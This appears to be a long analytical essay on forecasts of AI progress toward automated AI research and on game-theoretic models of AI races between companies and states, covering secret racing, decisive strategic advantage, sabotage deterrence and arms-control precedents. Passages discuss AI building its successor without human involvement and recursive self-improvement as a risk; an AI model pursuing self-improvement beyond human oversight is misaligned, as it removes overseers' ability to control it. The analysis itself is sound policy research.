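In May 2026, Jack Clark gave odds on a stricter milestone, an AI building its successor without any human involvement. The Decoder reported that he put the chance at about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028. He later told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, that progress would speed up rather than stay the same or diminish. Clark was also one of more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who published a paper in September. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper describes "some tentative extrapolations" in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

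The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired, gives no single date and treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as possible. This range fits the evidence better than a confident claim that either a plateau or rapid acceleration is impossible, though it can look evasive beside a forecast for July 2027.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May gave much later dates. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median date for artificial general intelligence of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. To qualify, the AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the panel gave a median chance of 80 per cent, so the implied chance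 of it arriving by 2050 is only about 40 per cent.

AI could automate AI research long before it met that definition, so an expert could accept 2050 for general intelligence and still expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. But AI that automates all white-collar work would come close to meeting the institute's definition, and forecasts for that differ by about two decades. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

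Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, was in between. In late July, its forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which has to pass harder tests. These forecasts and the institute's predate METR's November assessment.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

I. J. Good thought in 1965 that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect his argument about what such a machine could do.

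Recent forecasts of very fast growth are easier to check. One curve in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario, from April 2025, showed an 80 per cent horizon of four hours by the end of that year. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes, and a reader called this strong evidence against the curve. Another noted that the top score on the coding test SWE-bench was 75 per cent, while the scenario required 85 per cent by the end of the month. The readers were right about 2025, but by Naam's reading of METR's chart, Mythos reached four hours in early 2026, so the forecast was off by only a few months. The gap then widened. The scenario had AI completing months-long tasks by late 2026, whereas Todd estimates 30 to 40 hours for the best available models.

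The same forecasters later made the opposite mistake. In August 2026 even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. They now infer that speed-up from METR's assessment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. Three months later he expected one in 2027. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged the miss and looked for its causes, but such a large revision means the new dates could move just as far in either direction.

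Forecasts of a slowdown have done no better so far. *METR Time Horizons* argued in early 2026 that growth would probably return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning, which had been cheap to scale up while companies spent little on it, would become expensive once it took a large share of their compute. The argument was sensible, but METR still found exponential growth on checkable tasks in November. The forecast could still prove right, since it also covers 2027.

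Even the simple extrapolation was probably too slow. The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), predicted that within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take a person a month. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 50 minutes in early 2025 to a working month around autumn 2027. These cases are too few to show which kind of forecaster is more reliable, and they are not independent tests because the forecasts cover the same two years of progress.

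### What would separate a plateau from continued growth

A change of pace takes time to show up. If the doubling time for horizons rose from four months to seven, they would grow 3.3-fold over the next year instead of eightfold, a 2.4-fold difference that is barely more than METR's usual error for one model. An acceleration would show up sooner. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, after six months horizons would be 2.8 times as long as expected.

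The test also needs to be hard enough that models can still score higher. Three successive generations of models all scoring 30 per cent on a test that people can pass would be good evidence of a plateau in what the test measures, but three scores of 98 per cent would be almost no evidence. METR's longer tasks are useful because they leave room for improvement, so older and newer models can take the same test. If Anthropic's index flattened while horizons on those tasks kept growing, the index would no longer have enough difficult questions.

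Tasks that need judgement may help us tell which forecast is right better than another coding test would. The AI Futures Project expects AI's research taste to surpass that of the best human researchers during 2027, so METR's staff should start finding some AI-designed evaluations useful well before then. If they still reject all such evaluations at the end of 2027, while coding horizons keep doubling, Naam's view will look much stronger.

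According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Unlike a test score, perplexity keeps registering small improvements in the best models. But it cannot fall below the unpredictability of the text itself, and better prediction does not always make a model more useful.

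Todd also suggests watching the price of renting chips, which should rise if AI workers become much more valuable while chips stay scarce. This price had historically fallen by about 30 per cent a year, but it rose by 30 per cent in the four months before he wrote. He wondered whether the rise was only a temporary effect of popular coding tools. Companies do not choose these prices to make their models look good, but a chip shortage could raise them even if research did not accelerate.

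Even a long plateau in scores would not establish a ceiling, because someone might then find a new approach. It would be stronger evidence of one if companies had kept increasing their spending throughout. Flat scores during a deliberate pause would be evidence of neither a ceiling nor a failed feedback loop. They also would not test the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes that nobody slows down.

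## Contests with a finish line and contests without one

Whether a competitor in a capability race would slow down depends partly on how the race could end. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguishes three cases. In a finite game, the players know there is a last round or a finish line, as in a patent race, which ends when somebody gets the patent. In an infinitely repeated game, the rounds never end. In a game of uncertain length, the players know only that any round could be the last.

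The last two cases are almost the same mathematically. A discount factor is the weight a player gives the next round's payoff compared with this round's. If the factor is 0.9 and the contest has a 10 per cent chance of stopping before the next round, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A contest can therefore be certain to end eventually and still have no last round that anyone can plan for.

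The religious scholar James Carse used similar terms in a different sense in his 1986 book *Finite and Infinite Games*. His finite players play to win, and his infinite players play to keep the game going. Carse distinguishes games by their players' purposes, whereas game theorists classify them by their rules. Two companies could compete for decades with no known last round while each wanted only to defeat the other. Calling the AI race an "infinite game" in the game theorist's sense therefore doesn't imply any goodwill between the competitors.

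### Races for a single prize

Economists first studied research races that end with a discovery. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) is an early example. In its model, each firm decides once how much to invest, and a larger investment makes a discovery more likely at any moment. The first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, which ends the race. Suppose two firms would each take five years on average to make the discovery alone. The first discovery comes after two and a half years on average, and each firm wins half the time. If one firm doubles its rate of discovery, it wins two times out of three, and the average wait falls to 20 months.

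Unlike the firms in Loury's model, those in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) can react to each other along the way, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. For example, two firms are each three steps from a prize worth 10. They take turns and pay 3 for each step. The firm that moves first will spend 9 and arrive first. The other firm can foresee this, so it never takes a step. Even this tiny lead is enough to end the competition, though the winner still has to take all three steps to get the prize.

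A follower stays in the race longer when progress is uncertain. In the model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows. In a laboratory experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), people also invested most, on average, when they were tied.

### The first superintelligence as a finish line

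The best-known game about an AI race also has a finish line. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is high, differences in capability affect who wins much more than differences in safety do.

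Success is worth 1 to a team and disaster is worth 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that slightly cuts its safety level s wins more often, which gives it a benefit of s × e/µ per unit of safety cut. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 1/n per unit. The benefit and loss are equal when s = µ/(en). With µ = 2 and an enmity e of 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The table gives the risk for the same µ and enmity under different states of knowledge, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

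| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always makes the race safer. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk for five uninformed teams falls from 60 to 20 per cent. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except that they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two.

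Surprisingly, information about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts corners whenever the second team is close behind. But each team chooses how careful to be only once, so it can't use what it learns to reward a careful rival or punish a reckless one.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also study a single choice, in which two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause for safety. A state that pauses might still get there first, and its AI would be safe. A racing state is more likely to win, but its win brings a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe for both. A safe win has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C, where C can be greater than 1.

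The cost of catastrophe, C, largely determines what the states do. Suppose they are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible (0.2 on the paper's scale). By the paper's formulas, both race if C is below about 0.76. Between 0.76 and about 2.2, each prefers to do whatever the other does, so they need to trust each other. Above 2.2, each pauses whatever the other does. A fourth outcome is possible if one state leads. With C = 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses even though the other state races to catch up.

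This is a good answer to the claim that a state can never gain by pausing. However, it depends on the race ending with the first superintelligence, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation. The loser might instead go on to build its own. The risk would then no longer depend only on the winner's caution, because the loser's system could still cause a catastrophe, and second place would be worth more than it is in the game.

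### Whether to start recursive self-improvement

At an AI safety event in October 2026, some participants described recursive self-improvement as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Others disagreed. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who attended, worked out when the description fits. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two players who each decide whether to press a button that starts the process. Pressing it brings that player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players.

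If the damage from the two processes adds up, each player gets 1 − 2r when both press. A player who presses alone gets 1 − r, and the other gets −r. Pressing adds 1 − r to a player's own payoff, whatever the other does, so both press if r is below 1. If r is also above 0.5, both end up worse off than if neither had pressed, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. In Conitzer's example, r is 0.75, and both lose 0.5 by pressing when they would have got 0 by holding back. At r = 0.25, both press and are better off for it. At r = 1.5, pressing hurts even the player who does it, so neither presses.

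The result changes if the damage does not add up, for example because such processes either always end in disaster or never do. Each player then gets 1 − r when both press. Conitzer shows that at r = 1.5 the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which each player wants to match the other. A player does better to hold back if the other does, but if the other presses, the danger exists anyway and the player may as well take the benefit. He compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if living there alone, but each might if the other already had. It seems odd for both to end up lighting candles, and Conitzer suggests that people might do so out of habit, after years of lighting smaller ones safely.

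In this second version, no value of r gives a Prisoner's Dilemma. As Conitzer says, the truth is probably between the two versions. If a second process adds half as much risk as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 0.67 and 1, and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2.

Conitzer assumes that, apart from the risk, a rival's process brings a player neither benefit nor loss. He says that a value other than zero would not affect his argument, but it does affect how often the dilemma arises. If a rival's progress takes away as much as a player's own progress brings in, as it might for two companies fighting over the same customers, any r strictly between 0 and 1 produces a Prisoner's Dilemma in both versions. This case describes competitors better the more they care about their relative position.

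### What changes when nobody knows the last round

Pressing a button is a single decision, whereas AI companies decide again with every model how fast to go. Suppose that in each round two companies choose between restraint and racing, with these payoffs:

| A company's choice | Payoff if its rival shows restraint | Payoff if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint | 3 | 0 |
| Racing | 5 | 1 |

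If the companies play this game once, it is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both race. They also race in every round of a ten-round game if both know that the tenth round is the last. In round ten there are no later rounds to influence, so both race. In round nine they know that both will race in round ten whatever happens, so restraint earns nothing later, and both race again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each company ends up with 10 points instead of 30.

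Real people rarely reason this strictly. In experiments with a known number of rounds, they often cooperate until near the end. The argument also depends on the game. In Conitzer's Stag Hunt, holding back in the last round is reasonable if the other player does too, so knowing which round is last need not lead players to abandon restraint in earlier rounds.

Now remove the last round. Each company could promise to show restraint until the other races, and then to race forever. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. With a discount factor of 0.9, permanent restraint is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + ..., or 30 in total. A company that breaks it gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth 14. Breaking the arrangement is a bad deal. In general, with discount factor d, restraint holds if

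3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which means that d must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The numerator is what a company gains by racing first, and the denominator is the difference between its payoff in that round and in each round of retaliation.

Restraint holds only if the contest is likely enough to continue, though it doesn't have to last forever. If the contest has a 50 per cent chance of ending after each round, the effective factor is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Restraint is then worth 5.5 and racing 5.8, so restraint fails. If the payoffs also grow by 30 per cent a round, the factor rises to 0.45 × 1.3 = 0.585. Restraint is then worth 7.2 and racing 6.4, so restraint holds again. Rising stakes can therefore help, because they raise the value of future cooperation relative to the immediate gain from racing.

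In this example, restraint breaks down because the companies know where the race ends. Without a known finish line, each company would always have something to lose later by racing ahead now. This runs against the usual claim that nobody can slow a race with no end.

But restraint is only one possible result. According to the folk theorem, if players are patient enough, they can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. In this game, a company can guarantee itself 1 by always racing, so the two could settle on 3 each, 2 each, or an unequal split. Racing in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither company gains by being the only one to stop. The theorem shows that restraint is possible, but not how two companies that already race would get there.

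Researchers have begun to study how people and AI models behave in races of uncertain length. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players repeatedly choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development moves a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and avoids a safety cost. The race has a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onward, so it averages nine rounds. In the experiment, players who fall behind turn to unsafe development.

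*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses the same game to compare people with language models, which tend towards extreme strategies. Unsafe development always earns more within a round, but it raises the player's risk of losing everything at the end. A rival's unsafe choices don't affect that risk. People in this experiment don't know when the race will end, but they are competing for a final prize of 100, compared with an ordinary prize of 4 in a round. Their behaviour may therefore not carry over to a contest that has no final prize.

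### Restraint that rivals cannot see

The grim trigger works only if each company finds out what the other is doing. Suppose a company can race secretly for several rounds, earning 5 each time, before its rival notices. With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint survives a delay of six rounds but not seven. At 0.585, it survives only if the rival notices after a single round.

Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter a company. If the rival has the same chance of noticing in every round, a one-in-nine chance is enough when the company's discount factor is 0.9. At a discount factor of 0.585, the chance must be at least 71 per cent, so impatient companies need much better information than patient ones.

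A 5 per cent chance in each round that a false alarm sets off permanent retaliation also lowers the value of restraint, from 30 to about 24 at a discount factor of 0.9. A shorter punishment would reduce this loss, but it would deter less.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examine these problems in a race modeled on the one between AI companies. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 to 1 at every moment, and there is no finish line. Safety research advances at a fixed speed between 0 and 1. When the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's, but they still grow if both firms advance equally.

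The firms can race at full speed or "pace", advancing exactly as fast as safety research. The danger determines which of these can last. Suppose a firm's profits rise at a rate of 2 with its own capability and fall at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed. If the effective rate of disaster from racing is below 0.5, racing together is more profitable than pacing together, and the firms cannot sustain pacing. This is like Conitzer's case of r = 0.25. If the rate is above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

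At rates between 0.5 and 1, racing together and pacing together are both possible outcomes. At a rate of 0.9, firms that are tied each get 0.4 times their initial profit if they pace together and 0.345 times if they race. Both would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340.

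Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building an AI and releasing it. Rivals can see only released AI, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. Suppose profits and speeds are the same as before, and the risk jumps to a constant level as soon as AI gets ahead of safety. At a risk level of 0.9, their formula implies that pacing remains an equilibrium if the secret lead would raise the cheater's profits by no more than about 84 per cent by the time the rival's response took effect. At 0.6, the limit is only 9 per cent. Delay matters most when the danger is moderate. Above the upper threshold, pacing is an equilibrium however long the delay.

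When companies choose their speeds repeatedly, information makes the race safer because they can see a rival speed up and respond, and the prospect of a response deters the rival. Information made the race more dangerous in the game of Armstrong and colleagues, where teams learn how strong their rivals are but cannot respond to how they behave. The two results suggest that companies gain more by revealing whether they are keeping to an agreed pace than by revealing exactly how far ahead they are, though in practice it may be hard to show one without the other.

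Poor information can also delay a complete stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops cannot start again. When the danger is high compared with profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If they cannot monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps racing in the hope that the other will stop first.

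In a contest without a last round, successful pacing slows the race but does not give it a natural stopping point. Capability keeps rising at the speed of safety research. The firms hold back because of the threat of a faster race, and they would race again if that threat lost its force.

### When one round's lead carries over

In the simple repeated game, every round is alike, so a company that cheats gains an advantage for one round and then faces its rival on equal terms. This may not hold under recursive self-improvement, because a better AI today could make the next one easier to build.

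Suppose first that cheating brings a lasting but constant advantage, so that the cheater earns 2.5 in each round of retaliation instead of 1. For restraint to hold, the discount factor must now be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If the cheater earned 3 or more during retaliation, no amount of patience would be enough, because retaliation would leave the cheater no worse off than restraint.

Restraint is harder to sustain when a lead compounds. Suppose that the cheater earns only 1.5 in the first round of retaliation, but that this amount then grows by 10 per cent each round. Restraint then holds only for discount factors between 0.625 and 0.8. Companies below that range care too little about retaliation. Patience supports restraint when all rounds are alike, but above 0.8 it undermines restraint because companies give too much weight to the growing lead. At 0.9, restraint is still worth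 30, but breaking it is worth 140.

In the earlier case with rising stakes, all payoffs grew by 30 per cent a round, including the rewards for restraint, whereas here only the cheater's payoff grows. The temptation to cheat would be smaller if restrained companies also kept improving, as they do when they pace, or if the follower could catch up by copying. The example also assumes that the lead grows forever, which no real lead would do, but a long period of growth could have the same effect.

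One unusual round can lead companies to cheat even without a lasting lead. With a discount factor of 0.7, a company that cheats in an ordinary round gains 2 immediately and loses about 4.7 in future rounds. If the payoffs triple for a single round, perhaps because a breakthrough is within reach, the immediate gain rises to 6 while the future loss stays the same, so a company would cheat in that round. Its rival can foresee this, so restraint may break down earlier.

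A lead could also become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to shut out all rivals, which would give the contest a finish line. The repeated-game argument for restraint depends on competitors believing that a rival that falls behind will still be there to retaliate. Someone who thinks that the first company to automate its research will win everything should therefore expect restraint to be harder than in an endless race.

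### Racing that never ends but changes pace

In economists' models of step-by-step innovation, a lead carries over from one round to the next but never settles the contest. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) describes industries with two firms each. Every innovation lowers a firm's costs by the same proportion, and there is always another step. A firm that falls behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

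How hard the firms race depends on the gap between them. Tied firms do more research than a leader because one more step would move them ahead of an equal competitor. A leader already earns good profits and gains less from another step. In a race with a finish line, by contrast, the leader has the most reason to hurry because it is closest to the prize.

If each step is very large, a firm that is one step ahead earns almost all the profit in the industry, and its research falls nearly to zero. Its research resumes when its rival catches up, so the leader's pause does not mean that the race has ended. With the paper's benchmark interest rate and research costs, and assuming that tied firms sell identical products and nobody can copy, the equations imply that the firms are tied only about 17 per cent of the time. For the other 83 per cent, one firm is ahead and does almost no research while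 the other works to catch up.

A little copying between firms usually speeds up progress because it brings them level more often, and firms race hardest when they are level. But as copying becomes instant, research by all firms falls towards zero, since nobody can profit from a lead that disappears immediately. Competition itself then creates an economic stopping point. AI companies would reach it only if rivals could copy their advances almost at once and the companies had no other reason to keep going, such as customers who would pay for better products.

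The leader can also hide an innovation so that its rival cannot learn from it. When Aghion and colleagues allowed for this, they found that leaders sometimes hide innovations, but never when they are only one step ahead. A company with unreleased AI could have a similar motive, and the public gap between it and its rival would then understate the real one.

These firms face the same research costs however far ahead they are, so a leader has no advantage in making the next discovery. Recursive self-improvement could give it one. Aghion and colleagues come closest to modeling this in an extension where catching up gets harder as the gap widens. Leaders and tied firms then do more research because a lead is better protected, while followers do less, and ties become rarer. If a lead also made the leader's next step easier, as the feedback loop would, the leader would have even less reason to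 slow its research and the follower would have less hope of catching up.

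## What could end the race: a decisive lead, exhaustion, disaster or agreement

A follower with no hope of catching up may leave the race, or the leader may become strong enough to force it out. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other resources, large enough for "complete world domination". A smaller lead would be enough to end a capability race, since the leader only has to stop its rivals from competing. The race argument assumes that nobody gets such a lead. This is hard to reconcile with the argument's first premise, because the more each gain helps produce the next, the more a head start is worth.

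### What a two-month head start can become

Suppose two competitors follow the same growth curve, with one 0.2 time units behind the other. This lag is a little over two months if algorithmic efficiency starts growing at a rate that would triple it in a year. The table shows the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's on the three curves from the growth model, where a higher e means stronger feedback.

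| Time | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.44 |
| 1.8 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 9 |
| 1.99 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 441 |

The follower is two months behind on all three curves. With e = 1, the leader stays 22 per cent ahead. With e = 0.5, its percentage lead shrinks towards zero. With e = 1.5, the lead becomes enormous, because the leader can do far more with two months when growth is accelerating.

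A ninefold lead would probably not be decisive. Using Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, it equals about 14 points on the ECI, slightly less than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. A company with the better of those two models could take most of its rival's customers, but it couldn't stop the rival from training something better. The lead reaches 441-fold only about three days before the curve goes to infinity. Nobody could build weapons or factories in three days, and the curve would have stopped being accurate before then because real development cycles take time. Strong feedback therefore makes a decisive lead more likely, but we can't tell from the model how large that lead has to be.

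The example also assumes that the two competitors have the same resources and learn nothing from each other. If copying halves the follower's delay, then at t = 1.9 the leader is 4 times ahead instead of 9. If the leader earns more, buys more chips and so grows 20 per cent faster, it pulls away even with e = 1. Its lead rises from 1.22 to 3.3 over five time units, or about four and a half years.

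A leader also has to be willing to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It had 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, which may have been too few to win a war with the Soviet Union. Its government also did not want to start one. Instead, in 1946 it proposed putting nuclear technology under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. Bostrom uses this case to show that a country can have something close to a decisive advantage and not use it.

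### How long leads in AI last

Leads in AI have been shorter than four years. GPT-4 was clearly the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from OpenAI in November 2025. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. It later estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

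Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also said the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to twelve months.

These figures are good evidence that no company has had a decisive lead so far. They are weaker evidence about the future because they measure delay, and on the e = 1.5 curve the lead grew without limit even though the delay stayed at two months.

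Followers catch up quickly partly because they can copy the leader. They read published papers, hire the leader's staff and train their own models on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. Amodei wants to restrict unauthorised distillation and strengthen protection against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Theft could matter much more than distillation because the thief gets the model itself. If that model can do AI research, the thief gains that ability too, but still needs chips to run the model. Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated computing clusters and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

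Public rankings cannot show leads that companies keep secret. Amodei has written that Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. During those months, the company was further ahead than the models on sale suggested. If it had used the time to build a successor, its rivals might not have learned how far behind they were until it was too late to respond.

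### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that if one state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, bomb data centres. Since every major power could do this, none could expect such a bid to succeed. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

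Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state depends on how likely the sabotage is to work. If the state would gain 10 units of value from dominance and lose 5 from a sabotaged attempt, an attempt is worthwhile unless rivals have at least a two-thirds chance of stopping it. In their reply, *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that rivals would have that good a chance. A bid for dominance through better algorithms could look like ordinary training from outside, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. States can also protect their data centres by spreading them out or putting them underground.

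In the two-competitor example with e = 1.5, the leader is four times ahead at t = 1.8 and reaches infinite capability about two months later. A rival that waits for clear proof may therefore act too late, but acting on early signs may start a war over an ordinary commercial project.

If the threat of sabotage did work, it would prevent anyone from winning the race but would not end it. States could keep improving their AI as long as nobody seemed about to gain a decisive lead, and each would want better AI to detect and survive sabotage.

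### Finish lines that people name

Many people expect the race to end when someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Few companies have named in advance a point at which they would leave a race. But OpenAI decides for itself which projects are safety-conscious and what counts as close. Several rivals have since said they expect such systems within a few years, and OpenAI still competes with all of them.

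Superintelligence has become even less useful as a finish line. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) explains that the Trump administration uses the word for AI technology in general. On 19 November 2026, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States was already the world leader in superintelligence. If superintelligence in that sense already exists, nobody can win the race by building it first.

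The White House's July 2025 AI plan is called *Winning the Race*, but it describes the prize as global dominance. A country has to keep defending its dominance against anyone who improves, whereas it only has to reach the Moon once. This kind of winning therefore has no end point, which supports the race argument's premise that competitors care about their relative position at every level of capability.

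In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence first, and that Americans who insist there is one could provoke it. Xi Jinping has said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), though this is diplomatic language and doesn't prove much about Chinese plans. Chinese companies clearly compete to build better models, but a company that wants customers has no particular reason to risk everything on being first unless it believes that the first to reach superintelligence takes everything.

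### The Moon race and the nuclear arms race

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back before the end of the decade. The goal was fixed in advance, and everyone could see whether it had been achieved. Apollo 11 achieved it in July 1969. NASA's share of federal spending had already fallen from a peak of 4.4 per cent in 1966, and by the mid-1970s it was about 1 per cent. NASA cancelled three planned landings and sent its last crew to the Moon in December 1972. The Soviet Union gave up its own attempt in 1974, after all four test launches of its Moon rocket had failed.

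The race to the Moon ended because a second landing by a rival would have brought little prestige, and because neither side could do much with the Moon. But a company that came second to AGI would still have something very valuable to sell. The Moon landing also didn't end the superpowers' rivalry in space, which continued after 1969 with space stations and military satellites.

The nuclear arms race had no finish line. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967 and the Soviet one at about 40,000 in 1986, when the world had roughly 70,000. In 1968 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, presented calculations that warheads totalling 400 megatons would destroy 76 per cent of Soviet industry, and that twice as many would destroy 77 per cent. By that measure, each country kept building long after it made economic sense, partly because the other did.

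The arsenals then shrank to about 12,000 warheads by 2025, even though the technology had not reached a limit. A 1987 treaty abolished the two countries' intermediate-range missiles, and a 1991 treaty cut their long-range weapons. That autumn, George H. W. Bush announced he would withdraw most short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts within days. Politics mattered as much as the treaties, because the Cold War was ending and the Soviet Union could barely afford to compete.

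Nuclear arms control is the best precedent for ending a race that has no natural stopping point, but it took more than forty years and may be reversing. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China is expanding its arsenal.

AI would be harder to control than nuclear weapons for two reasons. First, a company that stops improving its models can fall behind within months, whereas a country that stops making warheads keeps the ones it has. Second, progress in AI is harder to count than missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic suggested in June 2026 that the agreements on intermediate-range missiles could be a loose model for a global slowdown, on condition that the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. Under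 the 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Inspectors could count chips in a similar way, but they couldn't count improvements in algorithms.

### Running out of money

Competitors might stop because they can't pay for the next step. A company that spends $10 billion on chips this year and increases its spending 2.5-fold each year would spend $97.5 billion over three years. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, the largest in history, raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News. Even a share sale of that size would not cover the three years of spending, so the company would also need its revenue to grow very fast.

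A shortage of money usually removes some competitors without ending the competition. After the telecoms crash of 2001, several companies that had laid fibre-optic cables went bankrupt. Others bought the cables cheaply, and internet traffic kept growing. If one AI company failed, its rivals could buy its chips and hire its researchers, and they might even progress faster for a while.

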